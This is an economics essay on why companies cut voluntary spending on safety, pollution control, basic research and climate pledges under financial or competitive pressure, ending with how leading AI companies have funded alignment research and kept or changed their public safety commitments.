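Safety can also suffer at companies that aren't short of money. A share price may drop sharply when profits fall just short of analysts' forecasts. When eBay missed a forecast by one cent in late 2004, its shares fell 22 percent. Managers who expect to miss a forecast narrowly can therefore gain a lot from a small saving.

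In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with those at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. They used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, as described in their account in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher when a company met or just beat the forecast. Financial weakness alone would not produce this pattern, because companies that missed the forecast had fewer injuries than those that met or just beat it.

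*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) puts the typical difference in injuries between companies that just met earnings forecasts and other companies at about 12 percent, and suggests two causes. Among companies that just met the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision. They were also higher where each employee had produced more, perhaps by working faster or longer.

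The difference was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where employers pay more compensation for injuries, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. All three make injuries harder for managers to ignore.

Analysts may encourage companies to neglect safety by setting profit targets, but they may also discourage neglect by asking questions. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

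Safety can also worsen during a boom. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased when world metal prices rose. When ore is worth more, a mine loses more revenue for each hour it spends on safety checks instead of production. Injuries fell when mines received extra cash without an increase in the value of their production, so during a price boom the incentive to keep producing outweighs the safety benefit of having more money.

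### Pollution and the legal minimum

Pollution mostly harms people outside the company, so managers have even less financial reason to prevent it. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) used government register data from 1990 to 2014 to examine toxic releases by listed American companies. They looked at three events that made money easier to get: the 2004 tax holiday, a rise in the value of property that companies could offer as security for loans, and a flow of money into mutual funds that temporarily raised some companies' share prices and helped them sell new shares.

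In a summary of their work, Xu and Kim report that toxic releases fell by 8 to 18 percent, or about 14 percent on average, when finance became easier. They also estimate that financially constrained companies spend 14 percent less on preventing or treating pollution. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, found a similar pattern after a change in American monetary policy. Plants whose parent companies had benefited more from the change released fewer toxic chemicals and were more likely to take steps against pollution.

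Xu and Kim's estimates of the social cost are less convincing. They calculate that an average company costs society $428 million a year by cutting $7.14 million from abatement. Their total for all companies over the whole period is about $8 billion. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because $8 billion would be the cost of only 19 such cuts.

The law limits how far companies can cut spending on pollution control. Where the air fails to meet national standards, regulators monitor polluters more closely and penalties are severe. Companies in these areas release 30 percent less pollution on average. Xu and Kim found that companies moved money towards abatement in these areas and did less abatement where the rules were looser. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, also reacted more strongly to a shortage of money than large ones.

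A modest cut in total abatement spending can remove most of the voluntary part. If a company spends $50 million on abatement and the law requires $40 million of that, a 14 percent cut removes $7 million of the $10 million it spends voluntarily.

Companies don't always meet the legal minimum, as the mines' safety breaches show, so figures on injuries and emissions reflect both voluntary and compulsory spending. Companies can also cut spending without breaking a rule. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a small earlier study by Filer and Golbe, in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that companies short of money may make cuts that injure workers without causing violations.

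### Why research should rise in a slump and often falls

Research also costs money now and pays off later, if at all. Yet there is a good argument for doing more of it in a recession, because engineers who work on research can't serve customers at the same time, and serving customers earns less when sales are slow.

Suppose a team costs $6 million a year whatever it does. A year of its research is worth $10 million in today's money but will bring in nothing for five years. In a boom the team could earn $15 million from customers instead, and in a slump only $8 million. A company with plenty of cash should assign the team to customers in the boom and to research in the slump. A company with no cash can't choose research even in the slump, because it needs the $8 million from customers to pay the team.

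In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment*, Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2012) studied 13,000 French companies between 1994 and 2004. They found that investment in research and development (R&D) was countercyclical at companies without credit constraints and became procyclical as constraints tightened. The shift to procyclical investment occurred only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets. Physical assets matter because a lender can seize them if the borrower doesn't pay, whereas unfinished research is of little use to a lender.

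At the more constrained companies, research spending fell steeply in recessions and did not rise in proportion during recoveries. If a company cuts its research budget by 20 percent in every recession and raises it by 10 percent in every recovery, a budget of 100 falls to about 77 after two cycles. Repeated short recessions can therefore cause a lasting drop in research spending, even if each recovery restores some of the money.

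*Did financial frictions stifle R&D investment in Europe during the great recession?* describes a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the euro-area debt crisis of 2012. When credit was tight, companies that were probably short of finance invested disproportionately less in R&D if their industries relied on outside funding.

### How total research spending can hide cuts

Flammer and Ioannou found that American companies facing expensive credit in 2007–09 maintained their R&D spending on average. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, reached a different conclusion using Census data that separate scientific research from product development. Companies that had to refinance during the 2008 crisis cut R&D substantially, mostly in basic and applied research. The effect on their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, appeared after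 three years.

In an earlier version of the work, Mezzanotti and Simcoe found that development spending remained essentially unchanged. This could help explain why total spending looked steady in the other study. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*, American businesses spent $337 billion on R&D in 2018, a fifth of it on research. If a company that split its spending this way cut research by 15 percent and left development alone, its total R&D spending would fall by 3 percent. A study of a few hundred companies could easily miss such a small change.

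The division between research and development can't fully explain why the two studies disagree about total R&D. The companies in Flammer and Ioannou's study all had large loans and may have found it easier to keep spending. Companies in industries that depend little on research did cut R&D, but the average doesn't show this. These results are consistent with companies protecting R&D that they expect to pay off soon, but don't show that they protected basic science.

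Mezzanotti and Simcoe think companies protected development partly because changing it is costly and partly because they feared their rivals. Companies did cut development when others with similar technology also had to refinance, apparently because they felt safer delaying a product if their competitors were likely to do the same. Competition can therefore protect the work closest to sale, so that most of the cuts fall on long-term research.

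### The retreat from basic science

Companies may also give up long-term research when they are not short of money. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) covers more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006, a period that included long booms. It compares the companies' patents with 452,297 scientific articles that had at least one author from these companies.

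Among companies that published at all, the average number of articles fell by about 60 percent, while patents roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. But companies already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, from about 19 articles a year to 14 over a decade. The decline was greatest in leading journals, and output in minor ones hardly changed. IBM published 1,212 articles in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

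Companies might have continued the research but stopped publishing it. In 1989, for example, IBM began to require its scientists to earn part of their internal performance points through patents. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi therefore looked at what investors and other companies would pay for scientific ability. In the 1980s, each additional article from an established research company was associated with about $900,000 of extra market value. By the end of the 1990s, the figure was about $295,000. Acquirers also stopped paying more for companies with strong publication records, though they continued to pay for patents.

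These prices help explain why companies did less research. If research had simply become more expensive, a company's existing knowledge should have become more valuable, because replacing it would cost more. Its value fell, which suggests that companies were benefiting less from doing research themselves. Science remained at least as useful to inventors, since patents cited it at least as often as before and the research they cited was no older. But companies could increasingly get ideas from universities and small start-ups, and they had become more specialised, so they could use fewer of their own unexpected discoveries.

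The estimates of value are correlations, and article counts are an imperfect measure of research. The total number of articles rose in the drug and energy industries, although the number in leading journals fell there too. Even so, National Science Foundation figures show a similar shift, with research falling from 28 percent of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21 percent in 2009.

### When rivals can use the results

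A company that publishes a discovery may help its competitors. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studies how this risk affects the amount of research companies do.

In their model, research makes it cheaper for a company to develop new products, but it may do the same for a rival. The company increases its research until

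b = γ + h

where b is what one more unit of research saves the company in development, γ is what that unit costs, and h is the profit the company loses because the rival uses it too. If a project costs $10 million and saves the company $14 million, it is worth doing as long as nobody else can use the results. If a rival's use of them would cost the company $6 million in profit, it should drop the project. It should do so even if the rival would gain $9 million, which would leave the two companies together $7 million better off.

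Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) tested the model in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, using data on 3,807 American manufacturers and about 800,000 scientific articles from 1980 to 2015. They counted citations to each company's articles in its own patents and, separately, in other companies' patents, giving more weight to companies that sold similar products. Companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. Their research also added less to their market value when rivals used it.

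The research a company uses itself is the most likely to help other companies. Articles that a company cited in its own patents averaged 1.1 citations from other companies' patents, compared with 0.1 for the rest. Over the period, rivals' use of corporate science grew faster than companies' use of their own, which may help explain the retreat from basic research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer don't claim to have proved that rivals' use causes companies to do less research, but they used differences in state tax credits to account for the possibility that a promising new field attracts both a company and its rivals.

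Research on an earlier period fits the same explanation. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* that companies in the 1920s and 1930s were more likely to invest in science if they were large and had few competitors. These companies could keep more of the benefit of their research, and American universities were too weak in some fields to supply the science they needed.

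### How far alignment research has the same features

Some alignment research resembles product development. If a company trains its current model to follow instructions more reliably, customers may notice within months. Research on supervising future models that are more capable than the people checking them is closer to basic science. It may have little commercial value until such models exist, and the company can't be sure which methods it will need. A company under pressure could therefore move staff from long-term to short-term alignment research while reporting the same total budget.

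Outsiders would find cuts to long-term alignment research harder to detect than neglected factory maintenance. American employers have to record injuries, and many factories have to report toxic releases, so researchers can eventually see some of the harm. There is no agreed way to count the failures that long-term alignment research would have prevented. Outsiders can test a released model for bad behaviour, which gives the company a reason to protect work that improves the results. But these tests reveal little about whether a project intended for models several years away has lost half its compute.

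The harm from a serious failure could also fall mainly on people outside the company. In the maintenance example, the company bore most of the cost of an accident and still had a reason to take the risk when it was short of cash. An AI company could go bankrupt and still pay for only a small part of a very large disaster. Its managers may care about the rest of the harm, but its expected profits would not fully reflect it.

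Whether rivals' use of the results discourages a company from doing alignment research depends on what the results do. A method that makes models more reliable may help a competitor win customers, which would give the company the same reason to hold back as the manufacturers in Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's study. But a company may benefit when rivals adopt a method that only prevents dangerous failures, because an accident at one company could bring public anger or strict regulation on all of them. For such a method, h in the model would be small or even negative.

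Each company may prefer to wait and use the safety research that others publish, so there is no guarantee that anyone will pay for it. Keeping the results secret would prevent this, but it would also leave other companies' models less safe and make it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the research.

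## Whether reputation holds spending steady when audiences change

A company that publicly promises to spend money on a cause risks its reputation if it stops. That risk restrains the company only if somebody notices the cut, cares about it and can penalise the company for it. People living near a chemical plant may care about its safety programme but never learn that it has ended. Shoppers may read that a manufacturer has dropped its climate plan and buy from it anyway. An employee may notice and care but have no other job to go to.

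All three conditions have to hold together, so they multiply. Let n be the chance that people learn of the cut, m the share of them who mind, and L what the company would lose if everybody learned of it, minded and acted. The expected cost of cutting is

n × m × L

Suppose a programme costs $10 million a year, L is $100 million, and 30 percent of people would mind losing the programme. If the chance that they find out is one half, the company would lose $15 million on average by cutting it, so it keeps the programme. If the chance is 3 percent, the average loss is $0.9 million, and cutting the programme leaves the company $9.1 million better off on average.

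The share of people who mind a cut, m, can also change after the company makes its promise. Reputational insurance, for example, loses much of its value if the people who judge the company after a scandal no longer care about the good works that earned it goodwill. If they now prefer the cut, m is in effect negative, and reputation gives the company a reason to break its promise.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

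Climate targets are a good test because each has a number and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which collects climate data from businesses. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

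Jiang and colleagues counted a target as missed if the company still reported it in 2021 but had not met it. They counted it as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before 2021 without having met it, but kept reporting other data to CDP.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies that issued a press release on the outcome | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
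| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The airline Finnair, for example, had a target for 2020 that was missing from its financial statements when that year came, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

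Some of these disappearances were probably harmless, since a company may replace an old target with a tougher one. The companies whose targets disappeared had also reduced their emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But for the disappeared targets that covered total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from the companies' own figures, and 63 percent of these companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 companies in all missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported it. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

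The missed targets drew little attention. The researchers found sustainability reports from 78 of these companies, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the miss. The press reported three of the misses, about 3 percent, and in all three cases the company had already admitted it.

Share prices did not reliably respond either in the three days around the news, and companies that missed their targets did not receive more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse press or, in general, lower environmental ratings. The study covered only 88 missed targets, so it could have failed to detect a small penalty. When the same companies had announced their targets, however, their press coverage became more favourable and their ratings rose.

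Two of the three publicised cases turned out differently. Newspaper headlines reported that FedEx and Kraft Heinz had missed their targets, and over the following days their shares fell roughly 4 to 6 percent more than otherwise expected. Shareholders of both companies also made environmental proposals the next year. Other news may have moved the shares, and two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that some people mind a broken promise when they hear of it. They also give other companies a reason to be less honest, since FedEx and Kraft Heinz had been more honest than most.

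Companies met their targets more often where the press was freer and where it wrote more about their emissions. Surprisingly, targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there are under more pressure to succeed and so would rather drop a target than miss it publicly, and that companies elsewhere may be reporting lower-quality successes.

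The study doesn't measure spending. A company can spend heavily and still miss its target because its sales grew, or meet it because lockdowns closed its factories in 2020. The study also relies on companies' own reports of their progress. It is good evidence that few people enforce such promises, but it can't show how many companies cut their budgets as a result.

### BP's low-carbon investment

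BP retreated very publicly from a plan it had announced on 4 August 2020. The British oil company had said it would raise low-carbon investment from about $500 million to about $5 billion a year by 2030 and reduce its oil and gas output by 40 percent (*Form 6-K*, 2020). It made this promise during the pandemic and lowered its dividend at the same time. The slack view would not predict such a promise when money was short. BP's chairman, Helge Lund, said that "societal expectations, technology and changes in consumer preferences" were driving energy markets towards low carbon.

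BP expected to make money from low-carbon energy, so some of this was ordinary investment rather than responsibility spending. BP later retreated partly because that investment did badly.

BP first scaled back its targets in early 2023, after a period of record profits for oil companies. It did so without asking its shareholders, as Morningstar reported from that year's annual meeting. A resolution calling for climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement won less than 17 percent of the vote. BP probably took this first step because high oil profits made the alternatives look worse, not because it lacked money.

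BP's net income did fall afterwards, from $13.8 billion in 2023 to $8.9 billion in 2024, according to the BBC's *BP set to scale back green investments as profits drop sharply*. BP froze new wind projects in June 2024 and moved most of its offshore wind business into a joint venture that December. The activist hedge fund Elliott then bought a stake and pressed for more investment in oil and gas. On 26 February 2025 BP published a new strategy, *Growing shareholder value*, which "retired" all of its August 2020 aims.

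| | Aim of August 2020 | Plan of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon investment | $3–4 billion a year by 2025, about $5 billion by 2030 | $1.5–2 billion a year |
| Oil and gas output in 2030 (barrels a day, or the equivalent in gas) | About 1.5 million | 2.3–2.5 million |
| Emissions from BP's own operations in 2030 | 30–35% below 2019 | 45–50% below 2019 |

The two documents define low-carbon investment slightly differently. BP had raised its plans since 2020, and the new figure was more than $5 billion a year below its latest guidance, a cut of over 70 percent. BP still planned to spend three or four times as much as it had before making the promise. It had already cut emissions from its own operations by 38 percent. Its new aim for those emissions was stricter than its 2020 aim but slightly looser than the 50 percent cut it had aimed for in 2022. The aim doesn't cover emissions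 from the fuel BP sells, so the company could meet it while pumping more oil than it had planned.

Debt and falling profits explain part of the cut. BP wanted to reduce its net debt to $14–18 billion by the end of 2027, and it lowered its total investment by $1–3 billion a year from its 2024 level. But it also raised oil and gas investment to about $10 billion a year, so it was moving money to where it expected the highest return as well as saving it. BP's chief executive at the time, Murray Auchincloss, called the company's earlier optimism about a fast energy transition "misplaced", according to E&E News' *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset*. Politics seems to have mattered less. President Trump had returned to office a month before the new strategy, but BP had begun its retreat two years earlier, and the reasons it gave were mostly about returns and cash.

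Other oil companies made similar choices. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that weak oil prices were reducing the large companies' profits and that most of their savings had come from low-carbon and chemicals budgets.

BP's shortage of money then ended when conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. In the third quarter of 2026 BP earned $8.46 billion, up from $2.21 billion a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *BP Slashes Net Debt as Earnings Soar* (2026). The National's headline was *BP posts highest quarterly profit in 18 years* (2026). Net debt fell from $22.3 billion to about $14 billion in three months, meeting BP's 2027 target more than a year early.

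If lack of money had been the main reason for the cut, we would expect low-carbon spending to start recovering. Instead, BP has continued to withdraw. It sold most of its clean-energy venture holdings in July 2026 and told investors in October to expect another write-down of $3–4.5 billion, mainly on its transition businesses (Norman, 2026, *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*). It has also put its American biogas business up for sale (Morningstar, 2026, *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens*). The comparison is imperfect because expensive oil gives BP more cash but also makes oil projects more attractive, much as high metal prices led American mines to put production before safety. BP will present its next strategy on 15 December 2026.

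BP's shareholders noticed the cut and could have punished BP for it, but Elliott and other investors had asked for more oil and gas. Shareholders were less willing to give up information. In April 2026 BP asked them to revoke two resolutions, passed in 2015 and 2019, that oblige it to publish extra climate data. It needed 75 percent of the vote and got 47 percent, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026).

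The new chairman, Albert Manifold, won 82 percent of the vote, which is low for such a vote; Lund had won 96 percent in 2024. Ferman (2026), in *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*, connects the protest with BP's refusal to put a climate group's resolution to the vote. About 26 percent also backed a request for evidence that new oil and gas projects would be profitable. ACCR, a campaign group that helped file the request, complains in *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline* that BP has still not supplied it. Many of these investors seem to have wanted more information from BP but not more spending on low-carbon energy.

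### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

For the banks, politics played the larger part. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group, began in April 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*. Many of the world's largest lenders joined and pledged to reach net zero, and membership peaked at nearly 150.

Banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas. TerraDaily lists six major American banks that left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and says Canadian and Japanese lenders followed. *Net-Zero Banking Alliance folds after mass exodus by members* reports that some American lawmakers had meanwhile alleged that membership broke antitrust rules.

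On 27 August 2025 the alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing membership with guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the United Nations finance initiative behind the alliance. The members agreed and also asked for work on how to continue the effort. ESG Dive (2025) expected that work to take six to 12 months. On 3 October the alliance announced that it was closing immediately. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier in 2025, shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left.

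Reports of the exits mention politics and antitrust law, not a shortage of money. But a financial motive is hard to rule out. A government that favours drilling may also make loans to oil companies more profitable, so a bank could have left to avoid a political fight, to win business, or both.

The alliance's greatest strength as a commitment was that banks joined it together, so any bank that left while most large banks belonged would stand out. This also made it vulnerable, because a joint pledge by competitors invites accusations of collusion, which lawmakers could hardly have made against a bank acting alone. Once the biggest American members had gone, leaving attracted less attention, so each exit probably made the next one easier.

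Banks that left the alliance didn't have to lend more to oil companies or less to wind farms. The alliance's guidance remains public, and Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall Street Exodus* (2025) notes that individual banks can still use it to set targets. The end of the alliance therefore shows how quickly companies may abandon a public pledge under political pressure, but not how much the banks changed their lending.

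### Programmes that continue without publicity

BP and the banks may not be typical. *Corporate climate scorecard 2025* (Gichuki, 2025) reports that the accounting firm PwC analyzed more than 4,000 companies and found that 84 percent had kept or strengthened their climate commitments, while 16 percent had scaled them back. Many were continuing without publicizing it. American companies have not abandoned their targets en masse either. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) found that 84 percent of the large companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, though many of the targets were at risk. In the broader Russell 3000, 34 percent of companies disclosed one.

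These figures are good evidence that companies have not generally retreated from climate promises, but weaker evidence about their spending. A company with a target may have no budget for reaching it, and targets can easily lapse, as those for 2020 showed.

A company may have sound reasons to keep a programme and stop talking about it. Suppose the supporters of the $10 million programme are mostly employees, who would notice its end without any publicity, so cutting it would still cost the company $15 million. Suppose also that some politicians attack companies that run such programmes, which costs the company $12 million on average if it advertises the programme and $2 million if it doesn't. Including the $10 million spent on the programme, advertising it costs $22 million and keeping it quietly costs $12 million. Keeping it quietly is also cheaper than cutting it, so the political pressure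 gives the company a reason to stop advertising the programme but not to stop funding it.

Diversity programmes raise the same difficulty. A company that renames its diversity office may keep the recruitment and mentoring schemes, or it may use the new name to hide a cut. Anyone counting the word "diversity" in annual reports would record a retreat in both cases. To tell them apart, one would need to know the programme's staffing and budget before and after the change, which companies seldom publish.

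Staying quiet about a programme can protect it for a while, but it also makes the programme easier to end, because outsiders who no longer hear about it won't notice when it stops. If the employees who valued it leave, or the company runs short of money, managers can then cut it with little damage to the company's reputation.

### What makes a public promise hold

A promise to "invest responsibly" can hardly be broken, because nobody can say what would count as breaking it. The climate targets for 2020 were specific enough for Jiang and colleagues to tell which companies had missed them. But a number and a date achieved little by themselves, since a company could stop reporting its progress. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give alignment research a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, but outsiders could check this only if the company showed how it used its compute.

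Someone has to check whether companies have met their targets when those targets fall due. The NewClimate Institute, a climate research group, complains that the current system rewards ambition more than action, and many companies have had outside bodies validate their targets without anyone later confirming that the targets were met. Jiang and colleagues suggest fixed dates for announcing results, like those for company earnings, and outside monitors to track targets that disappear. This would also be fairer to companies that admit missing a target, because those that stay silent would no longer escape attention.

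Checking whether a company has kept its promise doesn't help much if its audience no longer wants the promise kept. BP published its cut in detail, and investors who wanted more oil welcomed it. A promise is especially weak when the same event makes it more expensive to keep and changes what powerful people want. High oil prices made low-carbon investment less attractive to both BP and its shareholders, and the American election brought to power politicians who opposed the banks' pledges. People who live beside a refinery want it to be safe whatever the price of oil, but they usually have much less influence over the company than its shareholders do.

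A company can partly protect a promise from such changes by making it hard to revoke. BP's disclosure duties survived in 2026 because shareholders had passed them as special resolutions, so the board needed three-quarters of the vote to remove them. The $5 billion a year for low-carbon energy had no such protection, and the board withdrew it without a vote. But publishing climate data costs very little by comparison, and shareholders might not agree to bind a company to spend billions of dollars this way.

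## What AI companies have spent on alignment under pressure so far

The leading AI companies have grown throughout the years they have funded alignment research, so none has had to protect that research through a slump. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. But these companies do have strong rivals, and they never have enough chips for everything their researchers and customers want to do. Their record so far is therefore much better evidence of how competition and scarce compute affect alignment spending than of how a shortage of cash would.

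AI companies publish little about the money, staff or compute they devote to alignment, and none of the leading ones seems to have said how much it spends in dollars. The sums they announce are mostly grants to outsiders, such as the $10 million that OpenAI offered in December 2023. Staff numbers tend to come out when a team closes, and compute figures are even rarer. Public promises are not a reliable measure of spending, because a company can break a promise without cutting its budget or keep one while the budget shrinks.

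### Responsible-AI teams in the downturn of 2022–23

The technology downturn of 2022–23, when interest rates rose, advertising weakened and many companies laid off staff, is the closest thing to a test of how alignment spending holds up when cash is scarce. Twitter, Microsoft and Meta all had responsible-AI teams, which looked for bias, likely misuse and other harm in the companies' products. This work differs from alignment research, but funding it was just as voluntary.

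| Company | Cuts across the company | Cuts to responsible-AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | About half of all staff | All but one member of the team that studied its algorithms |
| Microsoft, October 2022 to March 2023 | 10,000 jobs, under 5% of staff | Ethics and society team reduced to seven people, then closed |
| Meta, September to November 2022 | 11,000 jobs, about 13% of staff | Responsible innovation team of about two dozen disbanded |

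Twitter was under the most financial pressure. Elon Musk had just bought it with borrowed money and said it was losing more than $4 million a day. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, said at the time that his department had lost only about 15 percent of its staff, with front-line moderators least affected. Advertisers soon notice if nobody removes abuse from a website, but hardly anyone outside would notice the end of research into its algorithms. The contrast fits the idea that companies short of money keep the work outsiders can see, but it lasted only days before Twitter also dropped thousands of contractors, including moderators. Musk also disagreed with much of the previous owners' approach, so some of these cuts might have happened even if Twitter had been profitable.

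Microsoft had plenty of money when it announced the job cuts in January 2023. It had earned more than $70 billion in its previous financial year, and it announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI the same month. The newsletter Platformer reported that the ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of the remaining members elsewhere in the company, and a senior manager told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The team's reduction looks more like an effect of competition than of the downturn. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and said that it had more people doing such work across the company than before.

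Meta's profits fell by about 40 percent in 2022, though it still earned $23 billion. It broke up its responsible innovation team, whose members could look for other jobs in the company but weren't guaranteed one, the Wall Street Journal reported. In November 2023 Meta broke up a second group, Responsible AI, and moved most of its members to generative AI products. Meta's revenue was by then growing by more than a fifth a year, so a lack of money can't explain the second decision.

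All three companies cut these teams by a larger proportion than their staff as a whole, as the slack view would predict, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A company that cuts 5 percent of its jobs usually closes some teams and leaves most alone, and journalists write about the closures that look bad. Some members of these teams also kept doing similar work under another manager. A fair comparison would count everyone who did such work before and after the cuts, but none of the three companies published that count.

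### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

OpenAI made its largest promise to alignment research in July 2023, just after this downturn. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The plan depended on compute because the team meant to build an automated researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and run it on a vast scale. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, as saying that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount".

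The amount depends heavily on how OpenAI's pledge is read. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, nobody ever told its members how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The word "secured" is also unclear, since a company may have ordered chips that will not arrive for years.

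Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year by July 2023, and its total then tripled every year, roughly as its compute spending has. The table shows the share of each year's total that alignment would receive under three readings.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total compute | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
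| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise in the fourth year with less than 1 percent of its compute, because the words "to date" fixed the amount at the 2023 level while the rest of the company kept growing.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said its compute came through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for spare chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

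Those refusals are better evidence than the budget of how OpenAI ranked the work. OpenAI had plenty of money after Microsoft's investment but not enough chips, and its managers, like those in the model by Hong and colleagues, repeatedly decided that additional resources would be worth more elsewhere. The team published one substantial paper in December 2023, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

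Competition for chips may be only part of the reason the team struggled to get compute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get compute afterwards. With Sutskever no longer at work, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If the first account is right, the budget depended on one senior person's standing in the company, which would make it fragile even if chips were plentiful.

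Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by calling for more safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models then in development over theoretical work on future models. Mezzanotti and Simcoe found a similar pattern in other industries, where companies under pressure protected product development and cut longer-term research. In August 2024 Altman described the promise as one to give "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work across the whole company. That would be much more compute if it meant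 20 percent of the current total, but it would cover a much wider range of work, some of which OpenAI would probably have done anyway.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and the announcement said many teams would contribute, so compute used outside Superalignment may count. Kahn's sources were anonymous and some may have been angry with the company, though they also risked losing their jobs or shares by talking. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much compute alignment research had used. But the promise fairly clearly didn't secure compute for the Superalignment team, which was announced with it.

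OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times. In October 2024 it closed a group that advised it on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small team called Mission Alignment, less than a year and a half after setting it up. Neither team mainly did technical alignment research, so these closures don't show how much OpenAI spends on alignment.

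### Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic had made a different kind of promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The company set capability levels and said it would not train or release models beyond each level until it had suitable safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Such a promise costs a company little while its safeguards keep up, but the company could lose much of its business if they fall behind.

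In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which dropped the commitment to stop on its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors went ahead. Anthropic also argued that no company could meet some of the requirements for the most capable models, such as protection against the best-resourced attackers, without help from governments and the rest of the industry. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

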